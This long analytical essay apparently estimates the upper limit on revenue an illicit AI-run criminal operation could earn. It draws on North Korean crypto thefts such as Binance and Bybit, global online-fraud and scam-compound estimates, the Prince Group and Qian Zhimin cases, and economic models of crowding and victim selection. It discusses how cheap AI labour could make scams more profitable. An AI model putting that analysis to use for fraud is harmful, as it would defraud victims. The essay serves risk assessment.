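The best-documented case is smaller. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that the FBI had disrupted FaceStealer, a North Korean campaign that used deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos, usually made with AI) in fraudulent online meetings. The campaign stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. That is about $270 million a year, around 4% of what the Binance theft brought in. The FBI seized the campaign's cloud infrastructure and more than 900 webcam videos of victims, so physical evidence supports this account. It is unclear how much the thieves could have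 stolen with ordinary deception.

The approach to Binance's second engineer closely resembles the one that worked on Ginco's employee in 2024, with a false recruiter and a job assignment that contained malicious code. AI may have made the approach quicker or more convincing, but the break-in can be explained without it. The ceiling argument depends on how much AI contributed. If people did it without AI, the human record is $6.36 billion, and AI's help would add to that. If AI contributed much, the human record is closer to Bybit's $1.5 billion, and some of the increase since then is due to AI.

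### A record made by five thefts

North Korea's total is heavy-tailed. Five thefts account for about $9.1 billion of TRM's $12.8 billion.

| Theft | Date | Sum | Share of the total since 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | October 2026 | $6.36 billion | 50% |
| Bybit | February 2025 | about $1.5 billion | 11–12% |
| Ronin | March 2022 | $625 million | 5% |
| Bitget | September 2026 | $387 million | 3% |
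| DMM Bitcoin | May 2024 | $308 million | 2% |

The other 95 thefts total about $3.7 billion, an average of $39 million each. A few large thefts also account for most of the money within single years. By Chainalysis's count, the Bybit theft made up about 72% of North Korea's takings in 2025. Three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen by all cryptocurrency thieves that year, according to Fortune (2025).

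Chainalysis reports that the average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026, but the increase seems to come from one theft, at Binance, rather than from a steady improvement in skill. If North Korea took $7.4 billion in 2026, it carried out about 40 attacks at that average. Without Binance, the other 39 or so would average about $27 million, roughly half the 2021 figure.

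Without the Binance theft, North Korea's 2026 total would be about $1 billion, less than it took in 2025. Nearly all of that $1 billion came from three thefts. Two were in April, $292 million from KelpDAO and $285 million from Drift Protocol, which are both services that run on blockchain software. The third was from Bitget, another exchange. However, without the Bybit theft, the 2025 total would be less than $0.3 billion by TRM's count. North Korea's other thefts therefore brought in far more in 2026 than in 2025, even though a single theft largely determined the total in both years.

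A ceiling based on the 2025 record would have been too low. It would have allowed no theft larger than Bybit's and no more than about $2 billion a year for North Korea, but the Binance theft was more than four times the size of Bybit's, and North Korea took 3.7 times that yearly limit in 2026. A ceiling ten times as high would have held, but it would have allowed any theft up to $15 billion, which is too loose to be much help to an exchange deciding how much money to keep in reserve.

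A simple model shows how surprising the jump was. In many heavy-tailed records, the share of cases larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^−α, so a smaller α means that extreme cases are more common. One can estimate α from the largest cases by using the smallest of them as a threshold. The estimate is the number of cases above the threshold divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their ratios to it. The four largest North Korean thefts before Binance (Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) give an α of 3 ÷ 2.5, or about 1.2.

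At that value of α, a theft larger than Bybit's had about a one in six chance of being at least as large as Binance's. With only four cases, the estimate is very uncertain. Values of α one standard error below and above it, about 0.5 and 1.9, give chances of one in two and one in fifteen. The model can't predict when the record will be broken, but a fourfold jump was well within the range to be expected from the thefts up to September 2026.

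A thief can't take more than the victim owns, so the power law can't hold above that amount. The size of the next record theft therefore depends less on past thefts than on how much money an attacker could reach.

### What limits a single theft

A thief who compromises a company can take only what the compromised people and machines can move, which may be far less than the company holds. The Binance theft took about 4% of the assets the exchange had reported in custody. A person familiar with the incident said that only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security found it "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large loss, and argued that companies should spread out their assets.

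The timing suggests that the amount stolen depended more on how much the thieves could access than on how fast they moved it. More than half of the money left in the first 20 minutes, and the transfers went on for almost four hours. At the opening pace, four hours would have brought in at least $38 billion. Part of the slowdown came from Binance closing down its systems during that time, but the thieves had probably also taken most of what they could access.

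The same limit makes the jump from Bybit to Binance hard to repeat. Binance is the largest exchange, so to beat the record thieves would have to reach a larger share of one exchange's assets or get into several companies at once. The second route looks more worrying, because Bybit and DMM Bitcoin both lost their money through suppliers, and a supplier may have many customers. The Justice Department said in November that North Korean hackers were increasingly targeting people who write and maintain open-source software, apparently to prepare broader attacks of this kind. One successful attack on widely used software could give them access to several companies' holdings.

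Banks can also limit thefts by holding back or querying payments. In February 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment orders in its name, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept dollar reserves. The New York Fed paid five, worth $101 million, and held back the other 30. Bangladesh recovered one of the five payments, $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, after a bank handling it queried a misspelling in the recipient's name. The remaining $81 million went to the Philippines, where much of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft in 2018.

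The Bangladesh thieves had nearly $1 billion within reach and got 8.5% of it. After the freezes, the Binance thieves kept about 56% of what they took, and the Bybit thieves about 97%. The Bangladesh thieves had equally good access to their victim, but several other institutions had to act on their orders before the money moved, and each had a chance to notice something odd. A blockchain transfer is final within minutes, and only some assets have an issuer who can block them afterwards.

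### A dozen people or several thousand

TraderTraitor, the unit that American investigators blame for the Binance theft, may have only a dozen or so members, according to experts cited by Bloomberg in the Straits Times report on AI skills. North Korea has thousands of hackers in total. Investigators or researchers have tied the unit to the thefts from Binance, Bybit, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, which total about $8.5 billion in two and a half years, or about $700 million per member if the team has twelve. The unit's smaller thefts and those by the rest of the programme make up about a third of TRM's total.

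The estimate of a dozen people is uncertain, and it leaves out others the unit depends on. North Korea picks students who are good at mathematics and science, gives them three to five years of specialised training, and sends the best to elite universities, so the top team comes from a much larger system. Chinese criminal groups launder the money. Keeping up the volume of attempts also takes people. Binance, only one of many targets, said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

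Few thieves can have a stronger motive than North Korea. The Binance theft was worth about a fifth of the country's yearly economic output. The Bloomberg article adds that North Korea's income from cryptocurrency now far exceeds its income from Russia, but that is doubtful. The Korea Times estimates that North Korea has earned $22 billion from supporting Russia's war since 2022, about twice the total thefts in TRM's figures for the same years. Even so, the government has a strong incentive to steal more and has spent years training people to do it, which supports the ceiling argument's premise that able people have tried hard.

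If North Korea's income depends on the small team's skill, adding thousands of average hackers, or an AI system that works at their level, would raise it little. An AI system as good as the top team could raise it more, because its operator could run many copies at once. But those copies would soon be competing for the same few companies that keep billions of dollars within reach of a handful of staff. The 57 failures at Binance suggest that attempts were already plentiful in 2026, although the one success there brought in more than TRM counts for all of North Korea's thefts in the nine years before.

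## Organised fraud, estimated from victims, workers and court records

Fraudsters persuade their victims to send the money themselves. In "pig butchering", a scammer starts a friendship or romance online, slowly wins the victim's trust, and then recommends an investment, often in cryptocurrency, that exists only on a fake website. Analysts can add up ransomware payments recorded on a public ledger, but much of the money from fraud moves through banks, and most victims never tell the police. Researchers therefore estimate the total from victims' complaints, surveys, or the number of people working in scam compounds. Court records sometimes show how much one organisation held.

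### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024. About 256,000 of them involved an actual loss, and those losses came to $16.6 billion. In 2025 losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion and complaints rose 17% to 1,008,597, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions* (2026). About 453,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned fraud and accounted for more than $17.7 billion of the losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

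Lukosiute and colleagues turn the 2024 figure into a world total with two multipliers. A former head of the complaint centre said that it heard from only 10–12% of American victims in 2016, so they multiply by 10 for the victims who stay silent. World economic output is 3.8 times that of the United States, so they multiply by 3.8 to cover everyone else:

$16.6 billion × 10 × 3.8 = $630.8 billion

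The same multipliers would turn the 2025 total into $793 billion.

The factor of 10 is the weakest part of this calculation. It would be right only if victims who don't report lost as much on average as those who do, and people who have lost their savings are much more likely to report it than people who have lost $50. If nine victims in ten don't report, and they lost a tenth as much on average as those who do, American losses would be $31.5 billion rather than $166 billion, and the world total would be about $120 billion.

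Smaller corrections also lower the figure. Britain's National Crime Agency estimates that victims there report about 14% of fraud, and at that rate the world total would be $451 billion. About 15% of the 2024 complaints gave an address outside the United States, so multiplying by 3.8 counts some foreign losses twice. Lukosiute and colleagues treat $631 billion as the top of a range that starts at $70 billion. The low end rests on an assumption they call extreme, that victims report 90% of cybercrimes.

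The FBI's total also includes some money that victims later recovered. A team at the centre freezes or recovers about 70% of the funds in certain US domestic cases of business email compromise. Those recoveries lower criminals' net proceeds but not their gross takings. The team also handles far less money than the $2.7 billion that victims of business email compromise reported losing in 2022.

### Surveys of victims

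Surveys avoid most of the reporting problem because researchers question a sample of people, including those who never reported a crime. Lukosiute and colleagues rely on a survey by Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022), who asked roughly 10,000 American adults about six kinds of cybercrime, described in plain language, in the summer of 2020. Lukosiute and colleagues preferred it to an Australian survey whose average loss came from only 40 people and a Dutch survey that didn't ask about money.

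The share of people who suffered each crime, multiplied by the average loss, gives the expected loss per adult per year:

| Crime | Share of adults affected in a year | Average loss | Expected loss per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card fraud | 1.082% | $3,545.95 | $38.37 |
| Advance payment for a benefit that never comes | 0.280% | $1,659.49 | $4.65 |
| Goods paid for but never delivered | 3.205% | $116.66 | $3.74 |
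| Goods delivered but never paid for | 0.344% | $419.07 | $1.44 |
| Extortion | 0.116% | $759.49 | $0.88 |
| Overpayment scams | 0.052% | $376.29 | $0.20 |
| Total | | | $49.27 |

Bank and card fraud accounts for 78% of the total, but only about 108 of the 10,000 respondents reported it, so the estimate is sensitive to a few people's answers. If one of them had reported losing $10,000 more, the average would have risen by about $1 per adult, adding more than $4 billion to the worldwide estimate.

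To reach a world figure, Lukosiute and colleagues adjust for inflation since 2020 (×1.25), divide by the share of cybercrime against individuals that the six crimes represent, and multiply by the 267 million adults in the United States and then by 3.8. Their table prints a result of $240 billion, but the formula beside it, which puts the share at 30%, gives less:

$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

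The same table lists the share as 14%, which would give about $444 billion. No share in the table gives $240 billion, which would require a share of about 26%. The headline figure is about $200 billion, and GovAI's summary page, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also gives that figure. The difference between $207 billion and $240 billion therefore has little effect, and the choice between 30% and 14% matters much more.

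The 30% comes from complaints to the FBI in 2019, and the 14% from complaints in 2024, after investment fraud and other crimes outside the survey had grown. Using 30% estimates individuals' losses around 2020 in 2024 prices. Using 14% estimates losses in 2024, assuming the six surveyed crimes cost as much as before while everything else grew. Given the report's own data, $444 billion is the better estimate for 2024. It would raise the report's total for cybercrime damage from about $500 billion to about $740 billion, still inside the report's 90% confidence interval, and cut the increase needed to add $100 billion from 20% to about 13%.

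Both shares are based on the number of complaints, not the money lost, though the paper notes that weighting by dollars may be more accurate. Investment fraud costs each victim far more than an undelivered parcel, so the six crimes probably make up a smaller share of the money than of the complaints, and weighting by dollars would then give a higher total. On the other hand, the 14% could be too low if victims of investment fraud are more likely to complain than other victims.

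The survey also gives a rough check on the FBI figures. Its rates imply about 13.6 million incidents a year in the United States, more than 50 times the number of FBI complaints with a loss in 2024. The average loss was about $970 per incident, compared with roughly $65,000 per complaint with a loss, so the FBI seems to hear from a small minority of victims who lost far more than the rest. The survey implies that Americans lost 3.3 times (at 30%) to 7.1 times (at 14%) as much as the FBI recorded in 2024. Since the FBI's total includes businesses, the multiplier for individuals alone would be somewhat higher, but a factor of 10 still looks too large.

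To estimate what businesses lose to fraud, Lukosiute and colleagues start from a British government survey of 2,180 firms. In a year, 43% had a breach or attack, 16% of those suffered some harm, and the worst incident cost a harmed firm £8,260 on average. They triple the cost to allow for other incidents, then scale up to all British firms, the public sector and the world. This gives about $200 billion. They classify $125 billion of that as the cost of repair, so criminals could have received at most about $75 billion. The tripling is a guess. The survey also had cost data from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so one very large loss could change the average a great deal.

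### Scam compounds in South-East Asia

The largest organised fraud operations run from scam compounds in South-East Asia, especially in Cambodia and Myanmar. Syndicates of mostly Chinese origin control the compounds and attract workers with false job adverts. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) estimated that victims in East and South-East Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023, and attributed a high proportion of those losses to organised groups in South-East Asia.

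Lukosiute and colleagues quote a different range from the same UN study, $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion a year, for the criminal networks' income. The first range counts losses by where the victims live, while this one counts income by where the scammers work, so it includes money from Americans and Europeans. Fortune reported that in 2025 the UN office put the scam centres' yearly profits at just under $40 billion. That is probably the income range, rounded up. Calling it profit makes the business sound larger than the estimate supports, because profit excludes what the gangs spend on buildings, guards and recruiters.

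The UN's newest estimate of victims' losses is much higher, at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for 2025 (McPherson, 2026, *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*). The same office values the region's methamphetamine, ketamine and heroin markets at a similar $75 billion to $109.7 billion a year, according to Koroleva (2026) in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that losses have at least tripled since 2023.

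Fraud probably grew by much less than that. The 2025 range adds Australia and New Zealand, and the ranges are so wide that the low end for 2025 is only 2.4 times the high end for 2023. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, a pace that would add about 60% over two years. Neither McPherson nor Koroleva explains how the UN office arrived at its range, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from a change of method.

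#### Headcount and income per worker

The other way to estimate what the compounds take is to multiply the number of workers by the income each brings in. The number of workers is fairly well supported. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that around 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion in online scams. *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the UN's crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), gives at least 300,000 people for the area that contains about three quarters of the known compounds. The United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress, estimated between 370,000 and 500,000 worldwide in 2024. The highest and lowest of the 2024 and 2026 figures differ by a factor of less than two.

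Estimates of income per worker differ by a factor of about 300. The Institute of Peace assumed an income of $350 per worker per day and got a total of $63.9 billion a year. That equals 500,000 workers at $350 for 365 days, so the institute seems to have used its highest headcount and assumed that everyone earned the average with no days off. With one day off a week, the total would be about $55 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues looked for a source for the $350 and didn't find one.

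They made two estimates of their own. The first used the monthly quotas of $25,000 to $50,000 per worker that people who had left the compounds described to journalists and aid workers. Multiplying by 370,000 to 500,000 workers gives $111 billion to $300 billion a year. They call this an extremely large overestimate, because a quota is a target and managers may set it mainly to frighten people. One woman who said she was among her boss's highest earners brought in a little over $30,000 a month. If she was near the top, the average must be well below the quota.

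The second estimate uses the prices that gangs charge to release a worker or sell one to another gang. A boss who can sell a worker, accept a ransom or keep the worker scamming should choose whichever brings in the most, so the price should roughly match what the worker would earn for the gang. The estimate is between $728.9 million and $35 billion if a worker stays for a year, an assumption the authors say has little backing.

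The ransom method probably underestimates gross takings. A buyer would subtract the cost of housing, feeding and guarding the worker, so the price reflects profit rather than income. If a gang can replace a worker cheaply with another false job advert, competition will also push the price down towards the cost of recruitment, however much the worker earns. A ransom also depends on what the family can pay.

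| Basis of the estimate | Workers | Yearly income per worker | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Peace, $350 a day | 500,000 (calculated) | $127,750 | $63.9 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, monthly quotas | 370,000–500,000 | $300,000–600,000 | $111–300 billion |
| Lukosiute and colleagues, ransoms and sale prices | 370,000–500,000 | about $2,000–70,000 (calculated) | $0.7–35 billion |

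Lukosiute and colleagues say their intuition is that the true figure lies between $35 billion, the top of the ransom range, and $111 billion, the bottom of the quota range. This is a sensible range because the ransom estimate is probably too low and the quota estimate is probably too high, but the data don't narrow it further.

The UN also reached its range of $27.4 billion to $36.5 billion by multiplying the number of workers by income per worker, but it published neither number. The range works out to almost exactly $75 million to $100 million a day, which suggests that the UN multiplied round daily figures. It could have used 250,000 workers who each brought in $300 to $400 a day, for example. Other combinations would give the same range, so the UN's estimate may rest on a guess about daily income as weak as the Institute of Peace's.

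Headcount will become a worse guide to revenue if AI systems take over conversations with victims. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that this could reduce demand for trafficked workers, or increase it by making each one more productive. In both cases, an estimate based on today's income per worker would miss the change.

### How far the sector estimates agree

Tracing cryptocurrency payments avoids guesses about workers and unreported crimes. Griffin and Mei (2024) traced the payments of pig-butchering gangs, and Chainalysis adds up the payments it can link to scams each year. Lukosiute and colleagues object that nobody knows what share of all fraud payments goes through cryptocurrency, so a traced total can't be scaled up to the whole sector. In the FBI's data, victims described $11.366 billion of their 2025 losses, or 54%, as related to cryptocurrency, according to FOX 7 Austin. Identifying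 every scammer's address would therefore still miss nearly half of the losses that Americans reported.

That makes tracing much less complete for fraud than for ransomware, where nearly all payments are in bitcoin. Blockchain analysts' scam totals are therefore closer to a minimum than to a central estimate.

| Method | What it covers | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, scaled up | Direct losses of people and firms worldwide | $70–631 billion |
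| Survey, scaled up | Individuals worldwide | $207 billion or $444 billion |
| UN estimate for 2025 | Victims in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand | $88–114 billion |
| UN estimate from workers' income | Compounds in ten South-East Asian countries | $27–37 billion |
| Range favoured by Lukosiute and colleagues | Scam workers worldwide | $35–111 billion |

The worldwide totals for individuals are consistent with the UN's regional total. East Asia, South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand produce roughly 30% of the world's economic output, so scaling the UN's 2025 range by output gives about $290 billion to $380 billion worldwide, which is between the two survey results. This is weak confirmation, because the UN's method is unknown and scaling by output ignores scammers' preference for some countries over others.

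Online fraud therefore probably takes between about $100 billion and $500 billion a year, of which the compounds take between $27 billion and about $110 billion. Even the lowest figure for the compounds is more than 20 times what ransomware gangs took in their record year. If the ceiling on an illicit AI operation's revenue were set at the sector total, it would be far higher for fraud than for extortion.

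Published totals in the trillions don't belong in this comparison. In 2018, RAND Corporation researchers produced three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate what attackers could destroy, without accounting for how often attacks happen. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third applies the losses from about 900 serious incidents to every company in the same industry. Lukosiute and colleagues note that the highest total would equal about 22% of world output, and interpret all three as estimates of the most that could be lost.

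### The Prince Group and other single enterprises

The best evidence of how much one organisation can take comes from criminal cases, not sector totals. The largest of these cases concerns the Prince Group, a conglomerate based in Cambodia. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman Prince Group Indicted Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds* accuses him of directing compounds whose schemes stole billions of dollars from victims around the world. On the same day, the department filed a claim to about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion.

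Cambodia sent Chen to China in January 2026, according to Soha's *Mỹ giáng đòn trừng phạt vào cá nhân, công ty*. Cambodian officials say that police have arrested at least six Prince Group leaders, including Chen, and that authorities have frozen casinos, buildings and other property worth nearly $1 billion.

The $15 billion is what the government says Chen's organisation held at one moment. It is more than seven times what North Korea stole in 2025, but converting it into yearly takings raises several problems.

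The first is the legal status of the sum. The government claimed the bitcoin through civil forfeiture, a case against the property itself that doesn't require a criminal conviction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint in Rem* makes its allegations "upon information and belief". Prosecutors call the coins "proceeds and instrumentalities" of the crimes. Proceeds are what victims lost, or what the gang bought with it, while an instrumentality is property used to commit a crime, such as money laundering. Some of the coins may therefore never have belonged to a victim.

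The value of the coins also changes with the price of bitcoin. At $15 billion, each of Chen's 127,271 coins was worth about $118,000. CoinTurk's *Çin, 5 milyar dolarlık Bitcoin varlığına el koymak için başvurdu* reports that in October 2026 Chinese prosecutors valued another 61,896 bitcoin at about $5 billion, or about $81,000 each. At that price Chen's coins would be worth about $10.3 billion. The $4.7 billion drop in a year comes from the price of bitcoin, not from a change in how much the Prince Group took from its victims.

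Finally, wealth builds up over years and excludes what the organisation spent. If the group bought its coins when bitcoin was much cheaper, they cost it far less than $15 billion. But the group must have spent a great deal on compounds, staff, bribes and luxuries. The hoard could therefore be worth more or less than everything the group ever took.

#### Wealth and yearly takings in the Qian Zhimin case

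The second hoard belonged to Qian Zhimin, whose company in Tianjin sold fake investment products between April 2014 and August 2017. She moved to Britain, where the authorities seized the bitcoin, and a court sentenced her in November 2025 to 11 years and 8 months in prison for money laundering. According to CoinTurk, Chinese prosecutors say the company raised 40.38 billion yuan (about $6 billion), about twice the 19.98 billion yuan (about $3 billion) that more than 102,000 investors lost.

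Over roughly 3.4 years, the company raised about $1.8 billion a year, but investors lost only about $0.9 billion a year. The two sums differ because the company used new investors' money to pay earlier ones, so the same yuan could be invested, paid out as a supposed profit, and invested again. The lower figure is the better estimate of what the fraud took, since investors got the rest of their money back.

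The 61,896 bitcoin are now worth about $5 billion, more than the investors lost in total and nearly six times what they lost in an average year. The company spent only part of its money on bitcoin and also bought property, cars and jewellery, so nearly all of the bitcoin's present value must come from the rise in its price since 2017. Britain's High Court ruled on 12 October 2026 that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, which will affect whether they can recover more than they originally paid.

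Nobody can apply the same correction to the Prince Group without knowing when it got its coins and what it paid for them. Prosecutors say it trafficked hundreds of people into its compounds, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Seizes About 15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2025). At the Institute of Peace's figure of $350 a day each, 1,000 workers would bring in about $128 million a year and need 117 years to collect $15 billion. Even at $50,000 a month each, the highest quota that Lukosiute and colleagues found, they would need 25 years. Either the group had far more workers than the trafficked ones, or it took much more from each victim than usual, or much of the $15 billion came from rising bitcoin prices and other businesses. The evidence so far is compatible with all three.

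#### Where one organisation ends

It is also unclear what counts as a single enterprise. Delphine Schantz of the UN's drugs and crime office told McPherson that the syndicates' operating model "looks like corporate franchising", with specialised departments for money laundering, trafficking and data theft that serve the whole network. Revenue estimates would differ greatly depending on whether they covered one compound, everyone who used the same launderers, or everyone linked to the same chairman.

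Scam operations linked to the Prince Group vary widely in size. In November 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on four people and 41 companies with links to the group. One of the four, Chui Kok Wa, is accused of running a scam network in Madagascar that took an estimated $400,000 from Americans, according to Soha. That is less than 0.003% of the value of the bitcoin in the American claim. Counting the network as part of the Prince Group would not noticeably change the group's total, but it would greatly change an estimate of what a typical scam operation earns.

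Qian's company, the clearer of the two cases, took between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion a year, depending on how one counts repayments. North Korea's hackers took about $2 billion in 2025, most of it from Bybit. The largest frauds and the largest thefts may therefore have had similar yearly takings up to the end of 2025, although fraud as a whole takes far more than cryptocurrency theft. Two cases aren't enough to establish this similarity, especially since one is a Chinese investment scheme that ended in 2017, not a modern scam compound. Prosecutors say that Chen kept ledgers of each compound's profits and the schemes its workers ran. Such records could show one large compound operator's yearly takings directly, with no need to estimate them from the bitcoin.

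## Economic explanations of why criminal income levels off

Ransomware gangs took about as much money in 2025 as in 2024, although they claimed 50% more victims. Income from online fraud and North Korea's thefts kept growing over the same period, so a theory of why criminal income levels off also has to allow for crimes whose income hasn't. Researchers proposed most of the limits below between 1983 and 2012. When they wrote about automation, they meant cheaper software, not AI systems that can talk to a victim for weeks.

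| Limit | How it holds income down | Crimes it affects most | Effect of cheap automated labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Criminals compete for the same victims | Phishing, spam, card theft | Tightens it if every criminal has the labour, may loosen it if one operator does |
| Cost of picking victims | Most people a criminal pursues never pay | Scams that need long conversations | Loosens it a great deal |
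| Choke points | Money has to pass through a few banks or helpers | Theft from bank accounts, sales of fake goods | Mostly leaves it alone |
| Trust and size | Criminals can't enforce contracts and fear informers | Crimes that need many people | Loosens it inside the organisation |
| Response | Victims, insurers and police react to losses | Large or repeated thefts | Could go either way |

### Crowding

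Phishing means tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake website. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) argued that phishing can't be an easy way to get rich, because it takes so little money or skill that it attracts newcomers until it pays no better than their other options. They borrowed their model from the economics of fishing grounds, where nobody can keep other boats out and the fleet catches fish faster than the stock recovers.

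The model starts with a pool of *X* dollars that phishers could steal. The pool refills at a rate *f*(*X*), which slows to zero as the pool nears the most it can hold. Phishers take *H* dollars a year. People who lose money tend to guard the rest more carefully, so each stolen dollar removes *m* dollars from the pool, where *m* is at least 1:

d*X*/d*t* = *f*(*X*) − *m* × *H*

The pool holds steady when *H* = *f*(*X*)/*m*. More phishing leaves a smaller pool, so as effort grows, the amount phishers can sustainably take rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

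Phishers keep working as long as an hour of phishing brings in more than it costs them, and most of that cost is the pay they could have earned elsewhere. New phishers join for the same reason. Income per hour therefore falls until it equals the cost of an hour, and phishers as a group then earn only enough to cover their costs.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that *E* million hours of phishing a year bring in *E*(100 − *E*)/25 million dollars. Revenue then peaks at $100 million, at 50 million hours. The table shows the effect of cheaper labour under open competition and under a single operator who has the pool to itself and chooses the most profitable number of hours.

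| Cost of an hour | Total takings under open competition | Takings of a single operator | Profit of a single operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $75 million | $44 million | $6 million |
| $2.00 | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| $1.00 | $75 million | $94 million | $56 million |
| $0.20 | $19 million | $100 million | $90 million |

Herley and Florêncio found that when the cost of an hour of work falls from $1 to 20 cents, competing criminals work more hours and end up with a quarter of the money. They concluded that phishing losses were probably shrinking as the tools improved. Herley said in Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* that automation lowers the barrier to entry and that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

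The result holds only if criminals already put in more effort than the peak level, which maximizes total takings. Herley and Florêncio dismissed the possibility that criminals would settle below the peak, arguing that this could happen only if the whole business were hopeless or something kept newcomers out. The $3 row is a counterexample. At that cost, criminals would lose money phishing at the peak level but can cover their costs by working half as many hours. A fall from $3 to $2 then raises total takings from $75 million to $100 million. Mass emailing is probably past its peak, since about two thirds of Americans had already received phishing emails by the time of the paper. Romance and investment scams may not be, because a worker has to spend a long time on each victim. For those crimes, cheap automated labour could raise total takings before crowding starts to lower them.

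Takings and profit also depend on whether one operator has the cheap labour or all of them do. If rivals pay $1 an hour and an illicit AI operation pays 20 cents, the AI operation can put in 75 million hours, at which point a rival who joined in would earn no more than its costs. Rivals therefore leave, and the AI operation takes $75 million at a cost of $15 million. Once rivals get the same technology, total takings fall to $19 million and the profit disappears. Herley and Florêncio cite a case suggesting that such an advantage might last only a few years. English privateers who raided Spanish and French ships from 1625 to 1630 earned more than the model predicts, but competition removed the excess within four years.

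Their estimate of actual phishing income is less convincing than the model. They multiplied 165 million American internet users by the 0.37% who typed a password into a phishing site each year, halved the result to allow for failed thefts, and assumed that each remaining victim lost the median of $200. This gives $61 million a year, or about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants that another team had counted on underground markets. They used the median because a few people's exaggerations might have inflated the reported mean of $886. But a median also leaves out genuine large losses, which can make up most of the money. Using the mean would give about $270 million a year.

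Florêncio and Herley later extended the argument to spam and password theft in an essay that Schneier (2012) quoted in *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons*. In a passage that Boing Boing (2012) reproduced, they wrote that "Cybercrime billionaires are hard to locate because there aren't any". The $15 billion in bitcoin that prosecutors link to the Prince Group casts doubt on that claim but not on the crowding model, which concerns the average criminal. Florêncio and Herley also wrote that a few criminals do well. But the ceiling argument depends on how much the most successful organisation can take, and a low average income is weak evidence of that.

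Crowding explains why a lot of criminal activity can bring in very little money. Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* cites a spam campaign in which 350 million emails led to 28 sales totaling $2,731.88. Ransomware's flat income fits the same pattern, although victims' growing reluctance to pay explains much of it.

### The cost of picking victims

Most people who hear from a scammer will never send money, and the scammer can't be sure in advance who will. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out how well a criminal has to tell the two groups apart to make a profit. Suppose that a share *d* of a population of *N* people are viable, meaning that the scam would work on them. The criminal pursues a share *t* of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a share *f* of everyone else (the false positive rate). Pursuing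 someone who never pays loses *C*, the cost per attempt. Pursuing a viable person earns *G*, which Herley defines as net of costs. The expected profit is:

*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*]

This is positive when *d* × *t* × *G* is larger than (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*. Dividing both sides by *d* × *f* × *G* gives the condition:

*t*/*f* > ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*)

The left side is how many times more likely the criminal is to pursue a viable person than a non-viable one. Take a scam that works on one person in 10,000 and earns $2,000 from each victim. If an attempt costs $20, the right side is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, so the criminal must be about 100 times more likely to pursue a viable person to break even. If an attempt costs 20 cents, the right side is 9,999 × 0.0001, or almost exactly 1, so a criminal who picked names at random would break even.

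A criminal who ranks people from most to least promising starts at the top, where real victims are most common, and works down. Herley showed that profit is greatest where *t* is rising exactly ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × (*C*/*G*) times as fast as *f*. Past that point, the next group of names costs more than it brings in. He calculated the results for a criminal who, given one viable person and one other, ranks them correctly 90% of the time. Such a criminal should pursue only 5.18% of viable people when the required ratio is 100, but up to 81.8% when it is 1. Applied to the example, his figures give these results for every million people:

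| | Attempt costs $20 | Attempt costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people pursued, out of 100 | 5 | 82 |
| Other people pursued | about 290 | about 182,000 |
| Earned from victims | $10,400 | $163,600 |
| Lost on failed attempts | $5,800 | $36,400 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $127,200 |

Cutting the cost of an attempt a hundredfold raises the money earned from victims about 16-fold and profit more than 25-fold. Cheap automated labour loosens this limit more than the other four.

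These gains are limited, however, because the 100 viable people in each million are worth $200,000 in total. Making attempts free could therefore raise the $163,600 by only another 22%. At one in 10,000, the 267 million adults in the United States include 26,700 viable people, worth about $53 million. Online fraud takes far more than that, so fraudsters must have scams that work on more people or earn more from each, and they must run a great many different ones. Cheaper attempts make a wider variety of scams worthwhile, because a $20 target is as attractive at 20 cents an attempt as a $2,000 target is at $20. Herley's formula takes *d* and *G* as given, so it can't be used to estimate how many smaller targets exist or how much better an AI system would be at persuading them.

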